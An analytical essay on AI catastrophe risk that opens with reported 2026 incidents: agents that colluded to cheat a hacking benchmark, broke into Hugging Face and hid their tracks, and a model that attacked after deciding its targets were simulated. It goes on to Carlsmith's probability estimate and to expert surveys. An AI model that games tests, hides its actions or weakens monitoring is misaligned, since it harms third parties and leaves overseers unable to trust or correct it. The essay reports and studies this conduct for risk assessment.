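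One possible excuse is that the model thought everything was part of the exercise. In August, AISI described the evidence on this as mixed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less extreme results in models from other companies.

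Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Anthropic has also replayed four earlier incidents in which a misconfiguration connected its models to the open internet during tests. The newer models did harm less often in these replays too, but still at rates that Anthropic found concerning.

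### How a pessimist and a sceptic read the incidents

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, draws the pessimistic conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra judges that July's events were more than half of the way from the typical cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. A typical case had involved a single agent that edited a test or looked up the answers, whereas the agents in July cooperated on a large scale, pursued long projects and tried to cover their tracks. Cotra fears that another jump of that size could lead agents to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer and more capable models, weaken the company's monitoring, and gradually take over its work as people delegated more of it.

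A sceptic would reply that the agents were trying to pass a badly designed test, not to take over anything. A LessWrong reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* pointed out that an estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs could not be attacked in the intended way, and that impossible tasks are well known to make AI cheat. The agents were also instructed to hack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI called "highly persistent" and has since shut down. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. A few refused to join or vetoed the worst ideas, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

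Both July incidents also support the human-frailty argument to some extent. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. Better monitoring might well have stopped the attack within hours. But the lack of monitoring is also a reason to doubt the checkpoints argument, because Schmidt had assumed that people would notice, and one of the world's best-resourced AI companies did not.

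People can easily claim afterwards that their theory predicted all this, so it helps to ask what each side would have said in June.

Yudkowsky and Soares would have expected agents with a trivial goal to seek resources, information and allies, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Another LessWrong reader wrote that what happened "was already predicted long ago", but admitted having foreseen few of the details. Cotra had foreseen few of them either, and even after the first news of the attack assumed that a few agents had broken out separately to steal the answers. Events were therefore worse than at least one worried expert expected. They also differed from the story of Sable, which hides from its makers until it is ready, because the July agents left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. That fits the rival view of the alignment researcher who criticised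 the book and predicted that people would see a series of larger and larger failures before any AI was able to win.

Barnett and colleagues anticipated the kind of failure fairly well. In November 2025 they named reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, among the most plausible future risks. They would have been less likely to predict its scale, since they believed successive versions of AI were becoming more controllable. Their confidence in learning from mistakes also assumes that developers notice them. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July.

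The evidence is less favourable to Pope and Belrose. One of their main reasons for optimism was that developers have full control over what an AI sees. But in July, more than a thousand agents read messages from one another that OpenAI had never meant them to see.

Other evidence from AISI favours the sceptics. In an analysis of cyber tests, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but that more capable models did not do so more often. If that continues to hold, cheating depends more on a company's training methods, which it can change, than on how intelligent its models are. The earlier *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no cases. That is reassuring about those models in that situation, but it would not have warned anyone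 about what happened in July, when different models had a different incentive to misbehave.

The improvement in newer Claude models is less conclusive because its cause is unclear. If training made the difference, developers noticed a fault and reduced it, as the sceptics said they would. If the models behaved better because they suspected a test, they could behave worse in real use. Suspicion alone can't explain everything, since Mythos 5 also said its situation was simulated and used this as a reason to attack. Researchers could learn more by comparing runs in which the newer models show no sign of suspecting a test, although a model may not mention every suspicion.

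METR's findings also have gaps that matter to both readings. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the main model involved. They did not study how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They relied heavily on AI to read the records, and mostly used a model that had played a small part in the attack.

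Together, the incidents are strong evidence that AI is not easy to control with present practices. They are much weaker evidence that catastrophe is nearly certain, because they do not show whether companies can fix these faults faster than new ones appear.

### Whether either side can be proved wrong

Barnett and colleagues argue that no observation could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is not much evidence, since its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would make anyone a suspect. A coworker who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.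 They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models or predict that such capable systems would be so easy to make friendly, and have fitted their theory to events afterwards. They call this method closer to theology than to science.

The comparison with the colleague is weaker than it looks, because training selects a chatbot for seeming friendly, while nobody selected the colleague from millions of candidates for seeming generous. A chatbot trained this way would seem friendly whether its aims were good or bad, so its friendliness is little evidence of either. Bad behaviour is stronger evidence because it appears despite the training. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore reasonably give failures more weight than successes, but they must give successes some weight, or the evidence could only ever support their theory.

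The supplement to the book lists several cases as evidence that AI has "alien drives", including blackmail by Claude in a test, cheating on programming tasks and antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all of these things, so the evidence favours "human drives" instead. But people do almost everything, from nursing strangers to committing genocide, so this theory is nearly as hard to refute as the one it replaces. Even a superintelligence with ordinary human ambition might be dangerous. The July agents encouraged one another and appealed to loyalty and sacrifice, which is certainly human, and they still broke into another company's computers.

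Pessimists predicted that AI would become general and act on its own when many experts doubted both, and those predictions could have failed. Their success does not favour the pessimists over Barnett and colleagues, who also expect powerful and independent AI. If two theories agree about everything that happens before a superintelligence exists, no earlier observation can favour one over the other, and it makes little sense to call only one of them unfalsifiable.

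In practice, the theories disagree on some points. Few of the people involved have said plainly what would change their minds, but several have made claims that events could contradict.

| Who | What they have said | What would count against them | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | Without specific evidence of murderous plans, the idea that AI has them is implausible | Specific evidence of such plans | The July agents broke rules and attacked companies, but not in order to kill anyone |
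| Barnett and colleagues | People can correct AI as it improves, unless it jumps at once from weak to overwhelming | Such a jump, or serious faults that persist through several versions | No such jump; newer Claude models attack less, for disputed reasons |
| Pope and Belrose | Direct adjustment of the network will remove secret plans | A model that keeps a hidden aim through training meant to remove it | The July agents did not have to hide a long-term aim, so they were not a test of this |
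| Byrnes | Powerful AI will not be trained as language models are; if it were, many optimistic claims would be plausible | Superhuman AI that developers train in basically the same way as language models | The leading public models are language models |
| Cotra | By about the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company | Realistic tests in which they try and fail | The deadline has not passed |

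Cotra's forecast is the most useful of these because it has a date and concerns an ability that researchers could test safely. Scoring it by whether anyone discovers a hidden operation by then would be a mistake, because agents able to set one up might not try to, and a successful one would be hard to find.

Yudkowsky and Soares are missing from the table because very little that a chatbot says or does would count as evidence against their argument. They would find it harder to dismiss repeated success in predicting a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

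## Turning the argument into a probability

An argument can have several plausible premises and still have an unlikely conclusion, because all the premises have to be true together. A forecaster can estimate the probability that they all are by multiplying the chance that the first premise is true by the chance that each later premise is true given the ones before it. Joe Carlsmith produced the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

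### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will permanently take power from people against their makers' intentions. The premises are about systems that make plans, understand what they could do with more power, and outperform the best people at tasks such as hacking or military strategy. These are the "advanced agents" in the table.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
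|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced agents become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Agents that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some agents in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
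| 5. This continues until almost everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Out of 1,000 imagined futures, 650 have advanced agents by 2070, 135 of those suffer the trillion-dollar damage, and 51 of those end in existential catastrophe. Each premise's probability applies only to the futures in which the earlier premises hold. The 40% for premise 5 is therefore the chance that people fail to regain control in a world where AI has already done enormous damage and everyone knows it, not Carlsmith's overall estimate of the chance that AI will disempower humanity.

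Carlsmith rounds the product to 5% and calls it a lower bound, since AI could take power even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous agent out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive to do so. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes himself as still substantially more worried about misalignment than a typical person at Anthropic, which he was about to join.

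Events can also change the estimate. AI agents are now on sale, and in 2026 AI proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove. A reader who thinks this makes premises 1 and 2 certain, but accepts Carlsmith's original figures for the other four, would put the risk at 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9%.

### Small changes in the premises

If all six premises had a probability of 90%, the product would be 53%. At 80% each it would be 26%, about half as much, and at 50% each it would be 1.6%. Yet few people could say what evidence would justify 90% rather than 80% for a premise such as "people have strong incentives to build them".

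Carlsmith found the same instability in his own estimate. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. So we can conclude little more from the 5% than that the risk is probably neither negligible nor overwhelming.

The probabilities of the separate premises are more useful than their product, because they show where two people disagree. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, went through the same six premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and quickly chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. These multiply to 69%, more than thirteen times Carlsmith's result. Premises 3 and 5 together account for a factor of about 5.3, and the other four for only about 2.5. Most of the disagreement is therefore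 about how hard it is to build safe agents and whether people could recover from a disaster, and little of it is about whether disempowerment counts as a catastrophe.

### Whether splitting the argument pushes the answer down

Soares thinks Carlsmith's figure is much too low, partly because of the method. A forecaster who wants to seem reasonable will avoid extreme probabilities and give each premise something near 50%. Multiplying n such probabilities gives roughly 1 in 2^n, which is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares suspects that it reflects the number of premises more than the evidence.

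Carlsmith had partly anticipated this. In an appendix he compressed the argument into three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%, almost the same as before. This is only weak evidence against Soares, because Carlsmith was used to thinking in six steps and was trying to keep his answers consistent. Soares tried both versions and got 77% from three premises and 69% from six, which he took as a sign that he had made the mistake himself. His estimates were hasty, so some of the gap could also be rounding.

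The bias could come from two errors. One is a reluctance to assign probabilities near 100%. A reader commenting on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* pointed out that anyone could add premises such as "and false vacuum decay hasn't happened yet" (a hypothetical physical event that would destroy everything). If a forecaster is too modest to give any such premise more than 99%, adding ten of them lowers the probability of a certain conclusion to 0.99^10, or about 90%, without adding any information.

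The other error is to forget that the premises may go together. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that humanity is either competent or incompetent at handling AI, with even odds. There are three safeguards. Each fails 10% of the time if humanity is competent and 90% of the time if it is not, so each has a 50% chance of failing overall. Multiplying 50% three times gives a 12.5% chance that all three fail. But the correct figure is

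0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%,

almost three times as high. Once the first safeguard has failed, humanity is probably incompetent, so the chance that the second fails rises to 82%. After two failures, the chance of a third is 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the right answer.

The multiplication is therefore sound if each probability correctly takes account of the premises before it, because the product is then the same however finely the forecaster divides the argument. The difficulty is psychological, since people have to imagine learning that several alarming things have happened and then ask what they would expect next. Carlsmith accepts part of this criticism. He told Soares that he was considering revising premise 5, because the worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage may largely be the ones where it can go on to take over. Doubling the probability of that premise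 to 80% would by itself raise his estimate to 10.3%.

How much the whole argument needs correcting depends on what links the premises. Carlsmith suggests that the links could be general incompetence, very rapid progress, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. But he sees no obvious connection between how hard alignment is and how soon advanced AI arrives. Early arrival should not make anyone much more confident that alignment is technically difficult, although it would leave less time to solve the problem.

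### Whether doom or survival needs more to go right

Soares also objects that Carlsmith treats doom as the outcome that requires all six premises to be true, so people survive if any one of them is false. He thinks it is closer to the truth that several things must go right for people to survive. As an example, he supposes that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which would make the chance of survival 22.5% and the chance of doom 77.5%. Soares uses these numbers, which are not his own estimates, to show that equally modest-looking probabilities can lead to the opposite conclusion.

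People who share this view often call the case for doom "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several failures would be enough. This assumes that each failure would almost certainly be fatal by itself. A forecaster who argues that humanity will probably have less than 20 years must also show that people would almost certainly die in that case, even if alignment turned out to be easy and researchers were careful. Carlsmith makes this objection to Soares's example. He thinks there is surely some chance of survival with less time, or with less competent researchers and an easy problem. If people had an even chance of surviving when at least one of the three conditions failed, their overall chance of survival would be 22.5% + 0.5 × 77.5%, or about 61%. The estimate of doom would halve, from 77.5% to about 39%.

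Some predictions need several unlikely things to happen. Carlsmith's example is a forecast that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Nobody would call a sceptic biased for splitting that forecast into separate events. Soares agrees that some arguments are like this, so he and Carlsmith disagree only about whether the argument for doom is one of them.

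Carlsmith seems right that this argument has at least two or three separate parts, since advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a serious problem, and people have to fail to solve or contain it. Soares is right that someone who gives six middling probabilities has not been neutral. But his framing of survival can push the answer too high for the same reason that Carlsmith's can push it too low. If a forecaster tries both and gets 5% one way and 77.5% the other, the answer depends heavily on the framing, and the forecaster should re-examine the premises before quoting either number.

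### When the argument itself may be flawed

Even a careful product of probabilities takes for granted that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for relaxing that assumption. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The first term covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second covers the case where it is flawed. An expert's report usually supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader has to judge how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely catastrophe would be in that case.

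Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

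They suggest looking for flaws in three places: the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculations. Suppose an AI company publishes a proof that its new system has only a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. The theory might be an account of how training shapes an AI's goals, and the model might assume that the company's tests resemble real use. To use invented numbers again, a reader might give the theory a 90% chance of being adequate, the model 90% if the theory is, and the calculations 99%. The whole argument then has about an 80% chance of being sound. If the reader would otherwise put the risk at 5%, the formula gives

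0.000001 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 1%,

which is 10,000 times the company's figure. A second proof could reduce this a great deal, but only if its flaws were independent of the first one's. Two proofs that relied on the same tests would probably fail together.

The same reader can apply the same doubts to a proof of doom. If the argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% and has an 80% chance of being sound, the result is

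0.99 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 80%.

An 80% risk is still terrifying, but the chance of survival has risen from 1% to 20%. If the reader thought the argument had only a 50% chance of being sound, the risk would be 52%.

Yampolskiy's 99.99% looks very hard to defend on this test. Suppose his argument would make catastrophe certain if it were sound, and that the risk would be 10% if it were not. He could then reach 99.99% only if the chance that the argument is flawed were at most about one in 9,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Arguments about superintelligence are much harder to check than most biomedical papers. Yampolskiy could avoid this problem only if he had other, independent reasons to think catastrophe nearly certain.

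The formula does not supply P(X|not A), the risk without the argument, and this is often what pessimists and sceptics disagreed about in the first place. Readers still need their own estimate of it, because a flaw in a proof of doom or safety does not prove the opposite. Given the company's safety proof, a reader who would otherwise put the risk at 50% should put it at about 10%, and one who would otherwise say 0.1% should say about 0.02%. The correction matters much less for moderate estimates such as Carlsmith's, unless the reader thinks the argument is quite likely to be flawed and would otherwise hold a very different view.

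### Checks to make before relying on an estimate

- Find out which routes to catastrophe the estimate covers. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, puts the risk from loss of control at about 6% if AI with broadly human-level abilities arrives by 2070, but the risk from all AI-related catastrophes at about 12%. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that a forecaster can lower an estimate just by defining the risk narrowly.
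- Take each later premise and imagine reading in a newspaper that all the earlier ones have come true. If the forecaster's probability now looks too low or too high, change it before multiplying.
- Write down a direct estimate of the conclusion before doing any multiplication, then list what would have to go right for people to survive and estimate that too. A large gap between the answers means that at least one of the inputs needs another look.
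- Recalculate with the lowest and highest values that seem defensible for each premise, and quote the range along with the central figure.
- If the answer is below 1% or above 99%, ask how likely the argument is to be flawed and what the forecaster would believe without it.
- Trace any precise-looking figure back to the judgements behind it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that one way of pacing AI development would leave an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% is a judgement that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the group had said 10%, the same policy in the same model would leave a risk of about 0.6%.

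## Reading surveys and forecasting tournaments

Readers who find Carlsmith's premises too hard to estimate can look at what other people believe. Surveys of thousands of people found that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or something similar at 5% or more, but that only 3% name existential risk as their greatest worry. These figures are compatible because one team asked how likely the outcome was, while the other asked what worried researchers most. A researcher may think that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about faked videos, which are already doing harm.

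### What the surveys measured

The 5% comes from an October 2023 AI Impacts survey of people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results. The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a University College London (UCL) study that let researchers answer in their own words.

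Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked people how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. In the newest survey, which Sandle (2026) reported in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

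| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2,778 authors, October 2023 | Probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline (a random 1,321 of the authors) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| UCL | More than 4,000 AI researchers, published March 2026 | The one thing that most worries them about AI | 3% put existential risk first |
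| Field | 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, published 2025 | Agreement with nine statements | 77% think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% think people overstate those risks |
| Delphi panel | 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Probability of different levels of harm from 24 risks by late 2030 | At least 10% for a catastrophe from 18 of the risks, if nobody adds safeguards |
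| Survey in Sandle's report | AI researchers, reported November 2026 | The pace of development | More than half would slow or stop it |

O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question because they think that asking for the probability of a catastrophe hides the variety of researchers' opinions. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says that the answers, which came from more than 90 countries, are valuable as evidence of current perceptions, not as predictions. That is a sensible use of them, but asking about only one worry also hides variety, because the figure would still be 3% if extinction were every other respondent's second-greatest worry.

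In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years, a larger share than for any other scenario. In the same survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, such as human extinction.

People may want to slow AI down out of precaution or worry about jobs, so support for a slowdown doesn't measure how likely they think catastrophe is either. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 35% of respondents would feel most optimistic if AI progress became slower over the next five years, while 39% preferred it to become faster. Opinion may well have shifted since then, after the events of 2026, but comparing that 35% with November's "more than half" is safe only if both surveys drew on similar people and offered similar choices. The phrase "slowing or stopping" also combines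 a mild preference with a drastic one.

The Delphi figures look the most alarming and are the easiest to misread. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy. At AIRO's conversion rate, $100 billion is equivalent to about 45,000 deaths, so the financial threshold is about 22 times lower than the threshold of a million deaths. Two experts could have given the same probability even if one imagined an expensive cyberattack and the other an engineered plague.

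The 24 risks overlap, so their probabilities can't be added up. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Even in a scenario with practical safeguards, the panel gave each risk more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be more than 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%.

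### Why the mean is three times the median

The AI Impacts respondents disagreed widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the researchers' estimates ran from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. The psychologist Julian Kauk put the same question to AI systems and compared their answers with the researchers'.

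A median depends only on the middle of the ranked answers, while a mean depends on the size of every answer. In an invented survey, ten people answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 16.3%, and the two highest answers contribute nearly three-quarters of it. If the person who said 70% had said 20% instead, the mean would fall to 11.3% and the median would not change. The lowest answers cannot pull the mean down as far as the highest pull it up, because no answer can be below 0%.

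The median is therefore the better guide to what a typical AI researcher thinks. Most researchers gave a chance of catastrophe below the mean of 16.2%, so that figure doesn't describe the average researcher's view. It is the probability a reader would reach by giving each respondent an equal chance of being right, having no idea which one to trust. This approach is coherent, but it is a strange way to treat experts, since some have thought about the subject for years and others have barely considered it. A report that gives only the median or only the mean leaves out the most important result, which is how much the researchers disagree.

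### How wording moves the answers

AI Impacts gave different versions of its questions to randomly chosen groups, so we can see how wording affected the answers. One group of 661 estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Their answers should have been lower than those to the general question, which covered every way AI could cause such an outcome. But about 51% of this group put the chance at 10% or higher, compared with 47% of those who answered the general question.

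A difference of four percentage points between two groups could easily be chance, yet the median doubled from 5% to 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so if the middle respondent is close to the boundary between two popular answers, a few people can move the median from one to the other. A change from 5% to 10% in surveys like this is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in opinion.

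Nearly everyone also answered a question in which they divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Respondents were told to assume that AI would one day outperform people at every task, which should raise the risk if it changed anything. Perhaps people who would have said 60% or 70% gave lower figures when they also had to assign probabilities to good outcomes.

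Wording affects dates even more. The respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When another group was asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap, because the second group had first thought about particular jobs such as surgery. Respondents also gave later dates when asked for the probability by a fixed year than when asked for the year at a fixed probability.

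Anchoring, the pull of a number that people see before they answer, has the largest effect. Grace and colleagues cite a study from the Forecasting Research Institute in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude lower, which is close to the difference between 1% and one in 100 million. People who answer in percentages may think of 1% as the smallest reasonable answer, but it will seem huge to someone who has just read the odds of a freak accident.

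AI researchers have more mathematical training than most graduates, and their estimates may be harder to shift. The researchers who had thought most about AI risk gave higher estimates, whereas they should have given the lowest if comparison with other rare events always lowered estimates. The graduates' answers are still a good reason not to treat a survey of the public as a measurement of p(doom).

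### Who answers, and when

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined, and told Scientific American that he objected to how the survey framed its questions (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If many sceptics felt the same and declined, the survey would overstate experts' concern.

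Of the invited researchers, 15% responded, and 47% of those who answered the general question said at least 10%, so we know that about 7% of the invited researchers would say this. The true share would be 7% if none of the researchers who didn't respond agreed, and 92% if all of them did. Only evidence about those researchers can narrow that range.

AI Impacts looked for evidence of selection bias. It paid people to take part and revealed little about the subject in advance, so that neither enthusiasts nor sceptics would have much reason to select themselves. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, which suggests that campaigners did not dominate the survey. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person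 contacted, but that seniority made little difference to the answers about risk. This evidence makes a very large bias less likely but does not rule out bias altogether. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suggested inviting about 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and offering each around $100, which might persuade more of the reluctant ones to answer.

The UCL survey had 53% more respondents than AI Impacts' survey, but a response rate of only 4%. AI Impacts adds in its *FAQ* that the UCL survey does not appear to report any attempt to measure or reduce non-response bias, or to explain fully how it chose whom to invite. AI Impacts has an interest in this comparison, but its point about size is correct. A larger sample reduces random error, but not the bias that arises when people who answer differ from those who don't.

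The choice of whom to invite can matter as much. Field wrote to 1,090 people, mostly authors from a major machine-learning conference, and 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also belonged to. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57 on the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while academics averaged 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. But there were probably only seven safety researchers, since they made up about 9% of the sample and all nine of their average scores are multiples of one-seventh.

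Field also found that opinions clustered. People who saw future AI as a tool without its own goals tended to think that we can always turn it off and that the danger is overstated. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should be concerned. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with safety researchers' ideas. Overall, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name.

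Field calls for clearer teaching of the basic concepts. That would be worthwhile anyway, but the correlation does not show that it would make people more worried. Learning the concepts may increase worry, but people who find the danger implausible also have little reason to read about it. Both explanations are probably partly true, and a survey taken at one point in time cannot show how much each contributes.

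Opinions also go out of date. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led a survey of national security practitioners, said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 all happened after the survey closed and would surely have influenced its results. The AI Impacts survey is three years old. Its respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI has since solved several such problems.

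The same researchers would not necessarily give a higher risk now. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task became 13 years earlier, but their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

People answering a survey have little time and nothing to gain from being right. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to do better with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk generally. Karger, Rosenberg, Philip Tetlock and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023).

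Participants began by forecasting alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams, where each side could try to persuade the other. Finally, each team read another team's written arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts on questions that would be settled within a few years. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 can't be scored this way, so for those they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say and for giving good explanations. To do well, superforecasters and experts each had to understand how the other group thought. This encourages participants to listen carefully but doesn't reward them for being right about extinction, and they could predict the other group's figure perfectly while still thinking it absurd.

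The groups disagreed more about AI than about anything else. Grace and colleagues list the median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Number who answered | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | Part of a group of 59 | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological experts | Part of the same 59 | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
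| General existential-risk experts | 15 | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. But the interval around it is very wide and overlaps with the superforecasters' interval, because there were few AI experts and they disagreed with each other. Later writers often report only one group's figure. Saeri and colleagues, for example, give the tournament's estimate as "roughly a 3% chance" of extinction from AI, which is the AI experts' figure.

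The gap was similar for a less extreme outcome, an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median was 2.13% and the domain experts' was 12%. Domain experts also gave higher probabilities of extinction from all causes together, at 6% against 1%, which has led some people to suspect that the experts are generally pessimistic.

The organisers had expected months of discussion to bring the groups closer, but participants exchanged millions of words and hardly anyone changed their view. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues call this the most puzzling scientific result of the tournament, since people who respect each other's judgement and share their evidence should tend to converge. A deep difference of principle could explain it, but there are less flattering explanations. Some participants may have doubted the other group's competence, since superforecasters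 could see the experts as people who had chosen a frightening subject, and experts could see the superforecasters as newcomers to it. People could also keep their own opinion about extinction without losing any reward.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. For four AI questions, the institute compared how much probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

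| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each question gives the factor by which that question favours the experts. The four questions all depended on how fast language models improved, so they are better treated as one question, which favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. Multiplying the four factors gives about 65, but this is valid only if the questions are independent. The smaller factor is still useful evidence, and it agrees with Todd's finding about more recent AI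 progress.

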